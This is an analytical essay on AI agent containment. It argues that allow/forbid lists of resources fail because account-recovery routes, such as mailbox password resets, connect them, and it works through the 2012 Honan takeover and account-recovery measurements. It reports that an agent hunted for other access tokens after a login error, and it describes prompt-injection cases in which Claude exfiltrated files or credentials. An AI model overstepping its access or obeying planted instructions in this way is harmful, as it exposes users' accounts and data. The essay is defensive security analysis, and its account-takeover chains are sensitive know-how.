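# Why useful agent tasks resist partitioning into safe and dangerous resources

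## What it means to sort an agent's resources into safe and dangerous

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by using tools. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The loop separates an agent from a chatbot, which answers and stops. An agent plans a step, takes it, observes the result and plans again, until it has finished the job or needs to ask something. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives the example of an agent that files the receipts from a business trip without following a prewritten sequence of steps. It transcribes each photo, picks out the vendor and the amount, and submits the claim through the employer's expense system. If the system flags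 a hotel bill as too high, the agent may ask to fetch the expense policy from a shared drive and then adjust its plan to comply.

A resource is anything an agent can use, such as an account, a website, a file, a device or another program. Users give an agent some of these without much thought and would never give it others, so a natural way to contain the agent is to write two lists. The mailbox, the calendar and the travel sites go on the allowed list, while the bank, the payroll system and the employer's administration pages go on the forbidden one. A rule that allows or forbids resources by kind is a resource-class partition. It works as long as the resources are independent, but often access to one allowed resource gives the agent access to several forbidden ones.

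### The appeal of a list

The partition resembles a sandbox, an environment in which a program can run without touching the rest of the machine. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes the sandbox around Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The agent can read and write in its working directory, and the sandbox blocks changes to files anywhere else. Its network traffic has to pass through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that restricts which domains the agent can contact and asks the user about new ones. The sandbox is meant to contain the damage even when somebody has tricked the agent.

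Other ways of controlling an agent rely on a person or a model to judge each action, and neither is fully reliable. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of the permission prompts they saw, and paid less attention to each prompt as the number of prompts grew. Anthropic also built a classifier, a second model that approves or blocks actions in the user's place. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted.

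A list of allowed resources avoids most of this. It is short enough to read, and an administrator can check it before the agent starts without guessing what the agent will do. The protection also doesn't depend on the agent's intentions, since an agent with no route to a bank account cannot empty it, whether the agent is confused, deceived or malicious. Two design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) favour the same approach. One is to keep a protection mechanism small and simple, because its mistakes do not show up in normal use and have to be found by inspection. The other is to deny access by default, because users complain when they are wrongly refused access but may not notice when an administrator forgets to forbid something.

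A sandbox works best when the agent's work stays inside it, as editing a folder of code mostly does. Anthropic acknowledges in its account of auto mode that anything requiring network access breaks the isolation. Wei and Xiong (2026) point out in *Access Control for Agentic AI* that deployed agents already buy, book and send mail. Nearly all of these agents' work happens outside the sandbox, so the only boundary left is the list of accounts they can use.

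### Accounts that open other accounts

Most online accounts have a second way in, account recovery, which restores access when the owner has lost the normal login. For example, when someone forgets the password to a shoe shop and clicks "forgot password", the shop emails a link for setting a new one. Saxe (2021) states in *Account Recovery (v3)*, a guide for people who build login systems, that recovery must be at least as secure as the login it replaces, because otherwise people will use recovery to log in. Saxe did this himself every year on the online portal through which his family held shares, because he could never remember the password. He got in by giving his mother-in-law's maiden name and his wife's date of birth, and the portal neither made him set a new password nor notified the account holder. A maiden name and a date of birth are not accounts or devices, so no list of forbidden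 resources would have included them.

A one-time code is a short-lived code, sent by email or text or generated by an app, that confirms a login or a change, such as the six digits a pharmacy texts before it shows a prescription. Saxe compares emailed codes and links to concert tickets, because whoever holds one gets in. He recommends that services make them expire quickly and check that they are used on the same device and in the same browser where they were requested. An agent working in its owner's browser also passes that check.

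Users can also log in to a service through a third party, called an identity provider. Google acts as one when a recipe site offers a "Sign in with Google" button. With single sign-on, one login through an identity provider gives a user access to many services. For example, an employee might log in each morning through Okta, which sells identity services to employers, and then open chat, payroll and the document store without typing another password.

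Software usually gets its own credential. An access token is a string that lets a program act on an account without the password. For example, a photo-printing app can use one to fetch pictures from an online album months after the owner clicked "allow". The token's scope is the list of actions it permits, such as viewing photos but not deleting them. Scopes tend to permit more than a given job requires. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives the example of a common type of token for code repositories, which lets an agent use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can reach. An agent with a job in one repository gets all of this access, whatever the job requires.

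A hub account gives whoever controls it access to many other accounts. For most people, the hub is their main email account, because shopping, photo and recipe sites send password resets there. For an employee, it may be the single sign-on account. In an access graph, accounts, devices and useful facts are points, and an arrow runs from one point to another if the first gives access to the second. A hub is a point with many arrows leaving it.

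### Permission and authority

Saltzer and Schroeder's best-known principle is least privilege, under which every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage from an accident and leaves fewer programs to audit when something goes wrong. Their paper opens with the example of an airline reservation clerk who can make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply. He perhaps should not be able to print the whole passenger list, so that a police request for it goes to the right level of management. A resource-class partition seems to apply the same principle to accounts. The travel agent program gets access to the mailbox, which it needs, but not to the bank account.

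Least privilege is harder to apply to agents than to airline clerks because it presumes that someone knows which permissions the job needs, and as Wei and Xiong observe, an agent's needs depend on a plan it has not chosen yet. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds that agents are valuable mostly because they are flexible, which tempts developers to give them a broad set of tools and credentials at the start. Proposals to set permissions task by task respond to this problem, but there is an older difficulty about what the word "privilege" covers.

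*Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) distinguishes permission from authority. Permission is what a program may do to the objects it can access directly. Authority is every effect the program can cause, either directly or through permitted interactions with other programs. For example, Alice has permission to read a system file and Bob does not, but if Alice sends Bob copies, he can still read it. Bob then has authority without permission, and neither user has broken a rule. In *Robust Composition* (2006), Miller's doctoral thesis, the example involves writing, and Alice writes whatever text Bob requests into the file. Both works note that it is unclear whether "least privilege" means least permission or least authority, and that the difference is enormous.

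Suppose the shoe shop takes Alice's place and an agent takes Bob's. The shop can change the password on a customer's account, and does so for anyone who presents the link it has emailed. The agent has permission to read the mail but none on the shop account. Its authority still covers both, because it can find the link in the mail and present it to the shop.

Miller's thesis expresses the point in sets. Let CP be a program's current permissions, and EA its eventual authority, meaning everything it will in fact come to be able to affect. Checking whether something is in CP is trivial. But EA contains CP and can contain a great deal more, so the absence of an account from CP does not establish its absence from EA, and Miller labels any check of this type "unsafe". He gives the same label to forecasts of which permissions a program might acquire later. EA itself is intractable, since it depends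 on how every program along the way behaves. What an analyst can compute is a larger set that is certain to contain it. The crudest such set, TA, follows every permitted connection and assumes that every program on the path is hostile. A tighter one, BA, takes account of the known behaviour of some of those programs. This gives

EA ⊆ BA ⊆ TA

and anything that lies outside BA or TA lies outside EA as well. (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues (2016), in *Permission and Authority Revisited*, later proposed formal definitions for these notions, which Miller had defined only informally.)

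A resource-class partition checks CP, so it limits permission, but safety depends on authority. Checking TA instead would count every account that might accept mail as proof of identity as reachable, and the only safe choice would be to forbid the mailbox. Checking BA is more useful but takes more work. Saxe's bank, for instance, restores access when he visits a branch with government identification. An analyst who knew this, and knew that the bank had no weaker procedure, could rule out recovery by email for that account. But someone would have to learn how each service recovers its accounts, and the short list was supposed to avoid that work.

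Saltzer and Schroeder saw part of this. They say that answering the question "Is there any way that O'Hara could access file X?" requires checking whether O'Hara has access, then whether he can change who has access, then whether he can change who may make that change, and so on. A password reset is a right to change who has access. They also admit that their paper concentrates on direct access, and call this perhaps the chief defect of their method, because they saw no conceptual reason to treat indirect access separately.

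An address that an agent needs for its work can also be used to steal data. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's sandboxed agent for office work, had a list of internet addresses it could contact, including Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to run. An outside party disclosed that a malicious file in the user's folder could carry both hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. The agent followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to that account. The filter allowed the upload because the destination was on the list. Anthropic then changed the filter to pass only requests carrying the session's own token. It concluded that an allowlist is better understood as a "capability grant", because allowing an address allows every function behind it.

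### Booking a trip

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a train and two nights in a hotel for a conference. The agent is allowed to use her mailbox, her calendar, and the rail and hotel sites, but not her bank, her cloud storage or her employer's systems.

The agent finds a hotel whose site requires an account, so it reads the sign-up code the site emails and enters it. The rail company emails a booking reference, which the agent copies into the calendar. A day later the hotel emails that check-in has moved to four o'clock. All of this ordinary work goes through the mailbox, which also receives the password resets for her cloud storage, a dozen shops, and possibly an account at her employer. Permission to read the inbox covers both the sign-up codes the agent needs and the codes that reset her existing passwords. Wei and Xiong make a similar complaint about sending, that permission to use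 a mail tool doesn't specify which emails the agent may send.

Read-only access, a standard precaution, does little to make a mailbox safe. Anthropic notes that an agent that can only read a database is fit for much wider use than one that can write to a live system, and for databases that is surely right. But an agent that can read a password reset code in a mailbox can use it to change the password on another account, without writing anything to the mailbox.

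If the mailbox is on the forbidden list, the agent has to stop at the hotel's sign-up form unless the user stays at her desk and reads out codes, which is a good part of the chore she wanted to be rid of. If the mailbox is on the allowed list, the agent can finish, but the forbidden list then describes its permissions and no longer its authority, because the agent may be able to use the mailbox to get into her other accounts. How much that matters depends on how those accounts handle recovery and whether they require anything beyond the mailbox, which the list does not record.

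*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) argues that each permission in a chain can look harmless while the combination is risky, so reviewing permissions one at a time misses the risk. It also describes an agent that cannot open sensitive data but can approve someone else's access to it. An office assistant would be in that position if it could not open the salary folder but could accept requests to share it.

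### Three reasons an agent might misuse the mailbox

The route does no harm until the agent uses it. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: overeagerness, honest mistakes, instructions planted by an outsider, and a goal of its own. Overeagerness and honest mistakes both occur while the agent is doing the user's task, and for containment they belong together.

An outsider can steer the agent by prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text the agent reads, which it then follows. Anthropic's standard example is an email that tells an agent searching the inbox to forward the last ten messages to a stranger. Mailboxes are vulnerable to this because anyone who knows the address can put text into them, and the same mailboxes receive reset codes. Sometimes the text comes through the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher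 emailed an employee and persuaded them to paste in a prompt that looked like routine setup but contained an instruction to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. An agent may also disclose mail without much trickery. In tests reported in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an agent that managed its owner's mailbox returned confidential messages unredacted, and at one point listed all 18 conversations that had arrived over twelve hours.

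An agent can pursue its task too far without any outsider's involvement. One agent in Anthropic's incident log hit a login error partway through a job and, without asking, began searching configuration files for other access tokens it might use. An agent with access to the user's mailbox could reset the password instead. If it did this after being locked out of the user's old account with the hotel chain, many users would be pleased. If it did the same after being locked out of the employer's expense system, the user might have to explain the reset to their employer. The agent could also reset the expense system password because it honestly mistook one account for the other.

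The remaining possibility is an agent with its own aims, for which other people's accounts are useful in themselves. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it did not see this in practice, although it tests every model for it. That statement was about the models of early 2026, and a containment rule usually has to work for later ones too. The company also warns in its containment post that more capable models are better at finding unexpected paths to a goal, often around restrictions nobody thought to write down.

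The partition is meant to hold whether an agent has been tricked, is trying too hard, or has plans of its own, and this is its main advantage over prompts and classifiers. Anthropic argues that if credentials never enter the sandbox, no user, model or attacker can get them out. But a password reset link in an allowed mailbox is a credential inside the sandbox, and it works equally well in all three cases.

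## The 2012 takeover of Mat Honan's accounts, worked as an access graph

On 3 August 2012, attackers took over the Google, Apple and Twitter accounts of Mat Honan, a writer for the technology magazine Wired, and erased his phone, tablet and laptop. They used account recovery to get from one account to the next, without guessing his passwords. Honan's *How Apple and Amazon Security Flaws Led to My Epic Hacking* (2012), published within days, draws partly on support records and emails and partly on what one of the attackers told him after he agreed not to press charges. No AI agent took part, but the case is small enough to work through completely, and the attack depended on a piece of information that one company treated as harmless and another as a secret.

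### From Amazon to Twitter

The attackers wanted Honan's Twitter name, which had only three characters. His Twitter page linked to his website, where they found his Gmail address. They entered it on Google's account recovery page, which displayed his backup address for password resets with some of the letters masked. The attackers could still recognise it as an address at me.com, Apple's mail service. This meant Honan had an Apple ID, which logs a customer in to Apple's mail, its iCloud storage and a service for finding or erasing lost devices.

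At the time, Apple's telephone support would issue a temporary password for an Apple ID to a caller who gave its email address, the billing address and the last four digits of a card on file. Honan's billing address was in the public registration record of his web domain. The attackers used that address, his name and an email address to get into his Amazon account through Amazon's customer service. Amazon accounts showed the last four digits of every stored card to anyone logged in, so the attackers could get the digits Apple required.

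The attackers called Apple's support line at 4:33 p.m., according to Apple's records. A confirmation of the password reset arrived in the me.com mailbox at 4:50, and Google's recovery email arrived there two minutes later. By 4:54 the attackers had changed the Google password. They erased the iPhone at 5:00 and the iPad at 5:01, reset the Twitter password at 5:02, 29 minutes after the call to Apple, and erased the MacBook at 5:05. At about the same time they deleted the Google account, which held eight years of messages. Honan was playing with his daughter and noticed only when his phone shut down.

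The attackers wiped the laptop and deleted the Google account only to stop Honan from getting back in. The laptop happened to hold the only copies of more than a year of photographs, covering his daughter's whole life. In an interview that Alabama Public Radio (2012) carried on 9 August, he said he had recovered the Google account with Google's online tools but had not yet recovered anything from the laptop.

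### Four digits at two companies

Honan's main complaint was that Amazon thought the last four digits "unimportant enough to display in the clear", while Apple accepted the same digits as proof of identity. Amazon's choice was reasonable for a shop, because customers with several cards need to tell them apart, and four digits let them do so without exposing the card. Gizmodo's *Amazon Says It Closed Its Glaring Authentication Hack Exploit* adds that an intruder in an Amazon account could not have sent goods to a new address without the full card number. Amazon therefore did protect against fraud that might have cost it money, but it had no particular reason to find out which other companies were using the last four digits as a secret.

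Apple's choice is harder to defend because those digits were never much of a secret. Honan points out that anyone who takes a pizza order by phone also has the customer's card number and address.

*SMS Goes Nuclear* (2021) describes the general pattern as a graph of accounts. Each account accepts certain credentials as inputs and displays personal details as outputs to whoever is logged in. The paper draws an edge between two accounts if the details one displays overlap with the credentials the other accepts. These details can be names, identity numbers, email addresses or social relationships. The paper also draws edges for linked logins. For example, someone already logged in to Gmail can open a linked Expedia account without a further check.

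This makes sorting resources by kind harder than it looked in the mailbox example. A mailbox is an obvious place to expect password resets, but four digits on an Amazon order page look harmless. A procedure at Apple made them dangerous, so inspecting Amazon alone would not have revealed the danger. An agent that a user allowed to return a pair of shoes could see those digits while doing so.

### Nodes and routes

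Hammann, Radomirović and colleagues (2019), in *User account access graphs*, introduced a formal model for connections of this type. The nodes of an access graph are accounts, devices, credentials and documents. Its edges have colours, because many logins require several things at once and many accounts have more than one way in. If several edges of the same colour lead into a node, access requires everything at their starting points. Edges of different colours represent alternatives. As a definition, an access graph is

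G = (V, E, C), with E ⊆ V × V × C

where V is the set of nodes, C the set of colours, and each edge consists of a starting node, a destination and a colour.

*I'm Surprised So Much Is Connected* (Hammann, Crabb and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example in which unlocking a phone requires the phone itself and either a fingerprint or a PIN code. The graph shows each of these two combinations in its own colour, with one edge for each of the two things required. The phone displays incoming text messages on its lock screen, and the owner's email account can be recovered by text message. A thief who has the phone but neither the finger nor the PIN can therefore read the recovery message and take over the email account.

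They call this a backdoor. An account has a backdoor for an attacker with particular abilities if that attacker can get in using at least one recovery method but not through the normal login alone. The recovery method may belong to the account itself or to a connected account, so a backdoor into a single sign-on account is also a backdoor into every account reached through it. The example also distinguishes full access to the email account from access to a session left open, which may not allow a password change. An agent in its owner's browser usually has the open session, which is enough to receive password resets from other companies.

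For calculation it is easier to write all the edges of one colour into a node as a single route, A → v, where A is the set of things the route requires and v is what it opens. The reachable set of a starting set S, written R(S), is then the smallest set for which two conditions hold:

- everything in S is in R(S);
- if A → v is a route and everything in A is in R(S), then v is in R(S).

The word "smallest" excludes any node outside S that no route has opened. We compute the set by starting with S, adding every node that some route opens from the nodes already in the set, and repeating until a round adds nothing. This process must stop because the number of nodes is finite.

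A partition names a set S of safe resources and a set D of dangerous ones. It is sound only if

R(S) ∩ D = ∅

that is, only if no dangerous item lies in the set reachable from the safe ones. In Miller's terms, R(S) is a bound on authority that takes account of how the services along the way behave. The bound holds only if the graph contains every route that the services will in fact honour.

The set reachable from two resources together can also be larger than their separate reachable sets combined, because a route may require both. The attackers got into Honan's Apple ID using his me.com address, billing address and card digits, and neither the billing address nor the digits would have been enough without the other.

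### The calculation for Honan's accounts

The starting set is Honan's name, Gmail address and billing address, all of which anyone could look up. Each later row in the table uses only what earlier rounds made available.

| Round | Newly reachable | Route |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Name, Gmail address, billing address | Public information |
| 1 | me.com address | Gmail address, through Google's recovery page |
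| 1 | Amazon account | Name, email address and billing address together |
| 2 | Last four card digits | Amazon account |
| 3 | Apple ID, with the me.com mailbox | me.com address, billing address and card digits together |
| 4 | Google account | me.com mailbox |
| 4 | Erasure of the iPhone, iPad and MacBook | Apple ID |
| 5 | Twitter account | Google account |

A sixth round adds nothing. (Honan does not say which email address the attackers gave Amazon. The table assumes it was the Gmail one. If it was the me.com address, the Amazon account and everything after it moves down one round, and the final set is the same.)

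The reachable set is larger than what the attackers used. Honan thought they could have used his mailboxes to reach his bank, or impersonated him in messages to the well-known people in his address book. They did neither because they wanted the Twitter name and some amusement. An access graph shows the limit of what an attacker could do but gives no information about motive, and an attacker with other interests would have used a different part of the same set.

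Suppose that in July 2012 Honan had given an assistant a list that classed shopping as safe and mail, devices and social media as dangerous. The list would have been unsound, because the assistant could have reached everything classed as dangerous from the Amazon account and some public facts. Taking Amazon off the safe side would not have fixed this, because the starting set in the table contains no accounts. Even a list that forbade every account Honan owned would have been unsound for an assistant that could browse the web and use a telephone, which few people would think to list as dangerous.

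### The route that mattered most

The table shows only one way into each item, so on the published facts, removing any route between the public information and Twitter would have protected the Twitter account that afternoon. The routes differ in what else their removal would have protected and in how easily an attacker could have found a substitute.

Honan stresses two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code from the owner's phone. If he had turned it on at Google, the recovery page would not have displayed his backup address, and he believes the attack would have stopped there. But he also reports that he used the same name before the @ sign at Gmail, me.com and Wired. An attacker who tried that name at me.com would still have had the same path to the Apple ID. Two-factor authentication would probably still have protected the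 Google account, because the reset email would no longer have been enough, but it would not have protected the laptop.

Removing either of the Amazon routes would have cut off the attackers' source of card digits, but only until they found another, such as the pizza shop.

Honan says he should have used a backup address unconnected to his other services. That would have removed the route from his me.com mailbox to Google and saved his Google and Twitter accounts, but the attackers could still have erased his three devices, which depended directly on the Apple ID. He also suggests that Apple should require a second proof of identity when a customer sets up remote erasure on a computer. That would have saved his photographs, but the attackers could still have got into both mailboxes.

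Apple's acceptance of the four digits and the billing address is the only route whose removal would have prevented all of these losses. Without it, the calculation ends after round 2, with the attackers holding Honan's name, three addresses, his Amazon account and the card digits. They would still have broken into his Amazon account, but they could not have used it to reach his accounts at Apple, Google or Twitter. Getting the digits from another source would not have helped them either, because Apple would not have accepted them.

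"Removal" has to mean that the weak route is gone, not just that a stronger one has been added. *PyTac* (Cooper, 2024), a University of Edinburgh student project that built software for these graphs, illustrates this with the locked phone. Adding a method that requires the phone, the fingerprint and the password makes the phone no safer while two of the three are still enough. The attackers could not answer the security questions on Honan's Apple ID, but Apple issued the temporary password anyway because it accepted the address and the card digits instead.

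Apple and Honan disagree about whether Apple's rules permitted this. A company spokeswoman told Wired that Apple's "own internal policies were not followed completely". But Apple's support staff told Honan twice that weekend that the address and the digits were sufficient, and the following Monday Wired got into a different account with the same kinds of information. Honan's evidence seems stronger, but who was right makes little difference to the graph. An analyst who drew it from Apple's written policy might have left out the most important route.

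Both companies restricted account changes by phone within the week. On Tuesday 7 August, Amazon stopped letting people change account settings such as cards and email addresses by phone, according to a Wired report that Gruber (2012) quotes. Silicon UK's *Apple And Amazon Up Their Security After Honan Hack* reports that Apple froze all Apple ID password resets by phone the same day. The Next Web's *Apple confirms Apple ID reset by phone suspended* (2012) includes Apple's confirmation, which directed customers to the online reset system. Apple also told Wired that it would ask for stronger proof of identity when phone resets resumed, according to IAPP (2012).

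These changes removed the route into Amazon and, at least for the time being, the telephone route into the Apple ID. None of these reports mentions a change to the display of card digits, but the display was much less dangerous with the Apple route closed. The same list, with shopping on the safe side and mail on the dangerous side, was unsound on Monday and closer to sound by Wednesday, though Honan had done nothing. *Formal Modeling with Account Access Graphs* (Radomirović, 2025) describes such changes as normal. Companies add and withdraw access methods, and users choose among them with varying care, so the connections differ for each person and keep changing. A company can also introduce a weaker form of recovery, and a user whose list had been sound for years would get no notice that it no longer was.

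### When access changes along the way

The table's calculation treats the graph as fixed and shows only who could get in. Honan's attackers also changed the graph as they used it. They replaced his passwords, so he could no longer log in, and then deleted one of the accounts.

*Tactics for Account Access Graphs* (Arnaboldi, Aspinall and colleagues, 2024) extended the model to cover such changes. It defines an access graph with state as a triple (V, E, A), where V is again the set of nodes, E gives each pair of nodes a set of labels for the access methods that connect them, and A gives each node the set of people who currently have access to it. In Honan's case, A assigned the Google account to Honan alone at 4:30 and to the attackers alone by 4:54. Soon afterwards, the node was gone from the graph.

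According to Cooper, eight operations change the graph, including creating or deleting an account, gaining access, and adding or removing an access method. Small programs called tactics combine these operations in sequence or as alternatives, and can check a condition before going on, such as whether a person has access to an account or could get it. Arnaboldi and colleagues used these tools to model an attack on Apple accounts through iPhones and showed that the same attack would not work against Google accounts on Android phones.

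Some changes fit easily into the older calculation. In a SIM swap, an attacker gets a phone company to move the victim's number to a new SIM card, so the victim's text messages go to the attacker. The analyst can record this new access in advance as one more route, from whatever the phone company accepts as identification to the text messages. As long as the number of accounts is fixed and people only gain access, the method of rounds still works, because there is a limited amount of access to gain.

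The order of events matters when access can be removed. The attackers reset Honan's Twitter password through his Google account and deleted the Google account at about the same time. If they had deleted it before the reset, they would have lost their way into Twitter. The fixed graph cannot represent this because it never removes access. It will therefore sometimes show a danger that no actual sequence of steps could produce, but erring toward caution is acceptable for someone trying to contain an agent.

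Access can also change through inaction. In 2009 an intruder calling himself Hacker Croll stole hundreds of internal documents from Twitter. Computerworld's *Hacker broke into Twitter email with help from Hotmail* relays the reconstruction by the news site TechCrunch, which had spoken to him. An administrative assistant at Twitter had named a Hotmail address as the backup for a personal Gmail account. The Hotmail account had since lapsed, and Microsoft recycled dormant addresses, so the intruder could register the address and receive the Gmail password reset there. Old messages in the Gmail account contained a password that also opened the assistant's work account. Messages and attachments there contained colleagues' logins, which led to the work mailboxes of Evan Williams, Twitter's chief executive, and Biz Stone, a co-founder.

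Like the attack on Honan, this one went from a backup mailbox to a main mailbox and then to the real target. In both attacks, a partly masked address on Google's recovery page pointed to the next step. Hacker Croll drew less attention than Honan's attackers because he changed the Gmail password back to the original, so the assistant could still log in and noticed nothing while he kept reading the mail.

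When the assistant entered the Hotmail address, the graph gained an edge between two mailboxes with the same owner. That edge was harmless until years of disuse made the Hotmail address available to strangers. A list of the accounts the assistant was using in 2009 would have omitted the Hotmail address, and a list of Twitter's company resources would have omitted both mailboxes. In its statement, Twitter confirmed the path from the personal mailbox to the work account but did not mention Hotmail. A person's access graph can also run through somebody else's mailbox. Twitter described an intrusion from around the same time in which somebody got into the mailbox of Williams's wife and from there into some of his personal accounts, including Amazon and PayPal.

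Twitter carried out a security audit and reminded its staff to choose strong passwords. A separate work password would have kept the attacker from reaching the company's documents, but a stronger Gmail password would not have helped, because the reset went to an abandoned address.

### Why no general test exists, and when a test is possible

The number of accounts can grow, because people open new ones and software can do so much faster. An agent may be able to register on websites, issue access tokens or start further agents, each with its own accounts. If a system can create new nodes without limit, the argument that the rounds must eventually stop no longer applies.

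Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* that the difficulty is fundamental. They represent a computer system as a table called an access matrix. Each row belongs to a subject, such as a running program, each column to an object, such as a file, and each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. Commands change the table. A command checks whether certain rights are present and, if they are, carries out a short series of operations. The six possible operations are entering or deleting a right, creating or destroying a subject, and creating or destroying an object. In one of their examples, Sam creates two files, Code and Data, which makes him their owner, and then gives Joe the right to execute Code and to read Data.

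A right leaks if a command adds it to a cell that did not already contain it. The system is safe for that right if no sequence of commands, starting from the present table, can make it leak. Leaks are often harmless, as with Sam's gift to Joe, so Harrison and colleagues recommend removing trusted people from the table before asking whether the system is safe. For Honan, this would mean asking what others could do without his cooperation, since he could always have given his password away.

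Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide, for every system and every starting table, whether the system is safe for a given right. Their proof uses permissions to simulate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols along an endless tape. No general method can predict whether such a machine will reach its final state. In the simulation, each cell of the tape is a subject, and each subject owns the next, which keeps the cells in order. The symbol in a cell is a right that the subject has over itself. The machine's current state is also a right of this kind, held by the subject for the cell being read. Each possible move of the machine is a command, and when the machine runs past the end of the tape used so far, the command creates a new subject. A right that stands for the final state appears in the table exactly when the machine reaches that state.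 A general method for predicting leaks would therefore predict whether any Turing machine reaches its final state, which is impossible. The same construction also gives a single system for which no algorithm can decide safety for all starting tables.

The theorem rules out a method that works for every system, but it might still be possible to prove a particular system safe. Harrison and colleagues wrote that the result should not "dampen the spirits" of people who verify operating systems. They added that these people had undoubtedly already realised they would have to work with restricted cases.

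They identified two restricted cases themselves. If every command performs only one operation, an algorithm can decide the question. Their argument was that deletions never help to produce a leak and that one newly created subject is as good as many, so the shortest route to a leak has at most

g(|S₀| + 1)(|O₀| + 1) + 1

commands, where g is the number of rights and |S₀| and |O₀| are the numbers of subjects and objects at the start. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found that deletions cannot be ignored in this way, and repaired the proof that a leak, if there is one, has a reasonably short demonstration. The case is not very realistic in any event. A single operation cannot both create a file and record who owns it, which almost any real system needs to do.

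The other case is a system whose commands can't create anything. The question is then decidable because the table has a finite number of possible states, but deciding it can take an impractically long time, since rights may be added and deleted in any order. If rights are never deleted either, the table can only gain rights, and the method of rounds answers the question, as it did for Honan's accounts.

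More useful models followed. O'Reilly's *Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter on these theorems, notes that in the same year Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system whose safety can be decided in time proportional to the system's size. Minsky and Sandhu later examined where the boundary lies between decidable and undecidable cases. *The safety problem in access control*, a reading list, includes two of Sandhu's models, the Schematic Protection Model (1988) and the Typed Access Matrix (1992).

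It can be possible to prove that nobody will ever gain a right, even in a system that allows unlimited creation. In an example by Tripunitara and Li, a user, Alice, owns a file, and anyone may create any number of new users and files. Only one command grants the right to read a file, and whoever uses it must already have that right. Nobody has it for any file at the start, so nobody can ever gain it, however many files they create. But the right to own a file leaks as soon as someone creates one, because the creator becomes its owner.

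This suggests restricting an agent's use of operations that change the graph, as well as its access to the accounts on the list. If the agent cannot open accounts, issue tokens or add recovery addresses, it cannot enlarge the graph, and a short calculation shows whether it can reach the bank. If it can do these things without restriction, answering that question requires an argument like the one about Alice's file, and there may not be one. The restriction does not prevent changes that other people make, such as a company's new recovery procedure or a lapsed Hotmail address.

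With real accounts, the lack of information about the routes is probably a bigger obstacle than the theorem. Honan's graph has about ten items, and he learned several of its routes from a person who had just used them against him. *Automated Mining of User Account Access Graphs*, a thesis from ETH Zurich, proposes to assemble a user's graph automatically from the data exports that privacy laws require and from the user's email archive. The archive is useful because services email their customers when they sign up, log in or change a password. Anyone else who can read the mailbox can learn just as much from these messages. Hacker Croll found the password he needed by going through the assistant's old messages from other websites.

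## How many accounts one mailbox can open: the measurements, 2010 to 2025

Nobody publishes a list of which online accounts give access to which others, but researchers can test this one site at a time by opening an account, claiming to have lost the password and recording what the site accepts instead. Several teams have done this since 2010, mostly by hand. At popular sites, access to the owner's mailbox is enough to get into roughly nine accounts in ten if the owner has set up nothing beyond a password. The share is much lower if the owner has added a second factor, and in one study the financial sites were an exception altogether.

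### Resetting a password by email

*The password thicket* (Bonneau and Preibusch, 2010) was the first large survey of how websites handle passwords. It covered 150 sites with free accounts: fifty shops, fifty news and other content sites, and fifty "identity" sites such as webmail services and social networks. About half were the most visited of their kind, and the rest were drawn at random from less popular ones. At each site, Bonneau and Preibusch registered an invented person, logged in and out, changed the password and requested a reset. According to *The 2FA Illusion* (Wang, Arora and Reiter, 2025), anyone who could read the customer's email could reset the password at 80% of the sites, and about a third emailed the forgotten password back. The other 20% asked security questions, either alone or in addition to the email.

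Bonneau and Preibusch called this reliance on email providers arguably the only single sign-on scheme in wide use, though nobody had designed it as one. They also reviewed the government password standards and found that none covered resets by email, because the standards were written for users who could go to a help desk.

Li, Wang and Sun, in *Email as a Master Key* (2018), asked whether someone with only the mailbox could get into the account, which is the question that matters for a partition. They started with the 500 most visited sites and dropped duplicates (Google alone accounted for 55), sites without logins, sites in languages they could not work in, and sites that required a local phone number or a membership. That left 245 sites where they could open an account, 239 of which had a recovery procedure. Email was part of recovery at 232 of the 239 (97.1%) and was enough by itself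 at 213 (89.1%). A phone was enough at 40 sites and security questions at 11.

The introduction to the same paper puts the share of sites that rely on email for resets at 92.5%. That would be 221 sites, which matches neither the 232 nor the 213 in the table of results. *Understanding Account Recovery in the Wild and its Security Implications* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2020), an extended version of the paper, repeats both numbers. The 213 is the safest to use because the rest of the analysis starts from it.

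The mailbox alone would open accounts at 194 of the 239 sites, or 81.1%. This is fewer than the 213 sites where it can be used to reset a password, because a new password is not always enough to log in. At 12 of the 213, customers log in with a username they made up, which the site does not reveal by email. That leaves 201 sites, or 84.1%. Another seven drop out because they check whether a login looks unusual. To find such checks, Li and colleagues logged in to every site from the same computer once a day for a week. Three weeks later they logged in again as if from another country, with a different browser and operating system. Only 14 of the 239 sites blocked them or asked for more proof, and seven of those had already been excluded for other reasons.

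These deductions apply more to a stranger abroad than to an agent. An agent in its owner's browser would probably pass a check for unusual logins, and it may also find the missing usernames, since browsers tend to store them. The relevant figure from this study for such an agent is probably 84.1%, and possibly the full 89.1%.

The data are old, but recovery procedures seem to change slowly. About 18% of the sites changed their recovery methods over two years, according to the extended version of the study. At that rate, someone with fifty accounts would still have to find and correct about nine outdated entries in their access graph every two years.

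### What a second factor changes

The 2018 count assumes that a password alone protects each account, which was realistic at the time. Only 35 of the 239 sites offered a second factor, and all 35 left it off by default. Li and colleagues cite an estimate that at most 6.4% of Google's users had turned it on in 2015.

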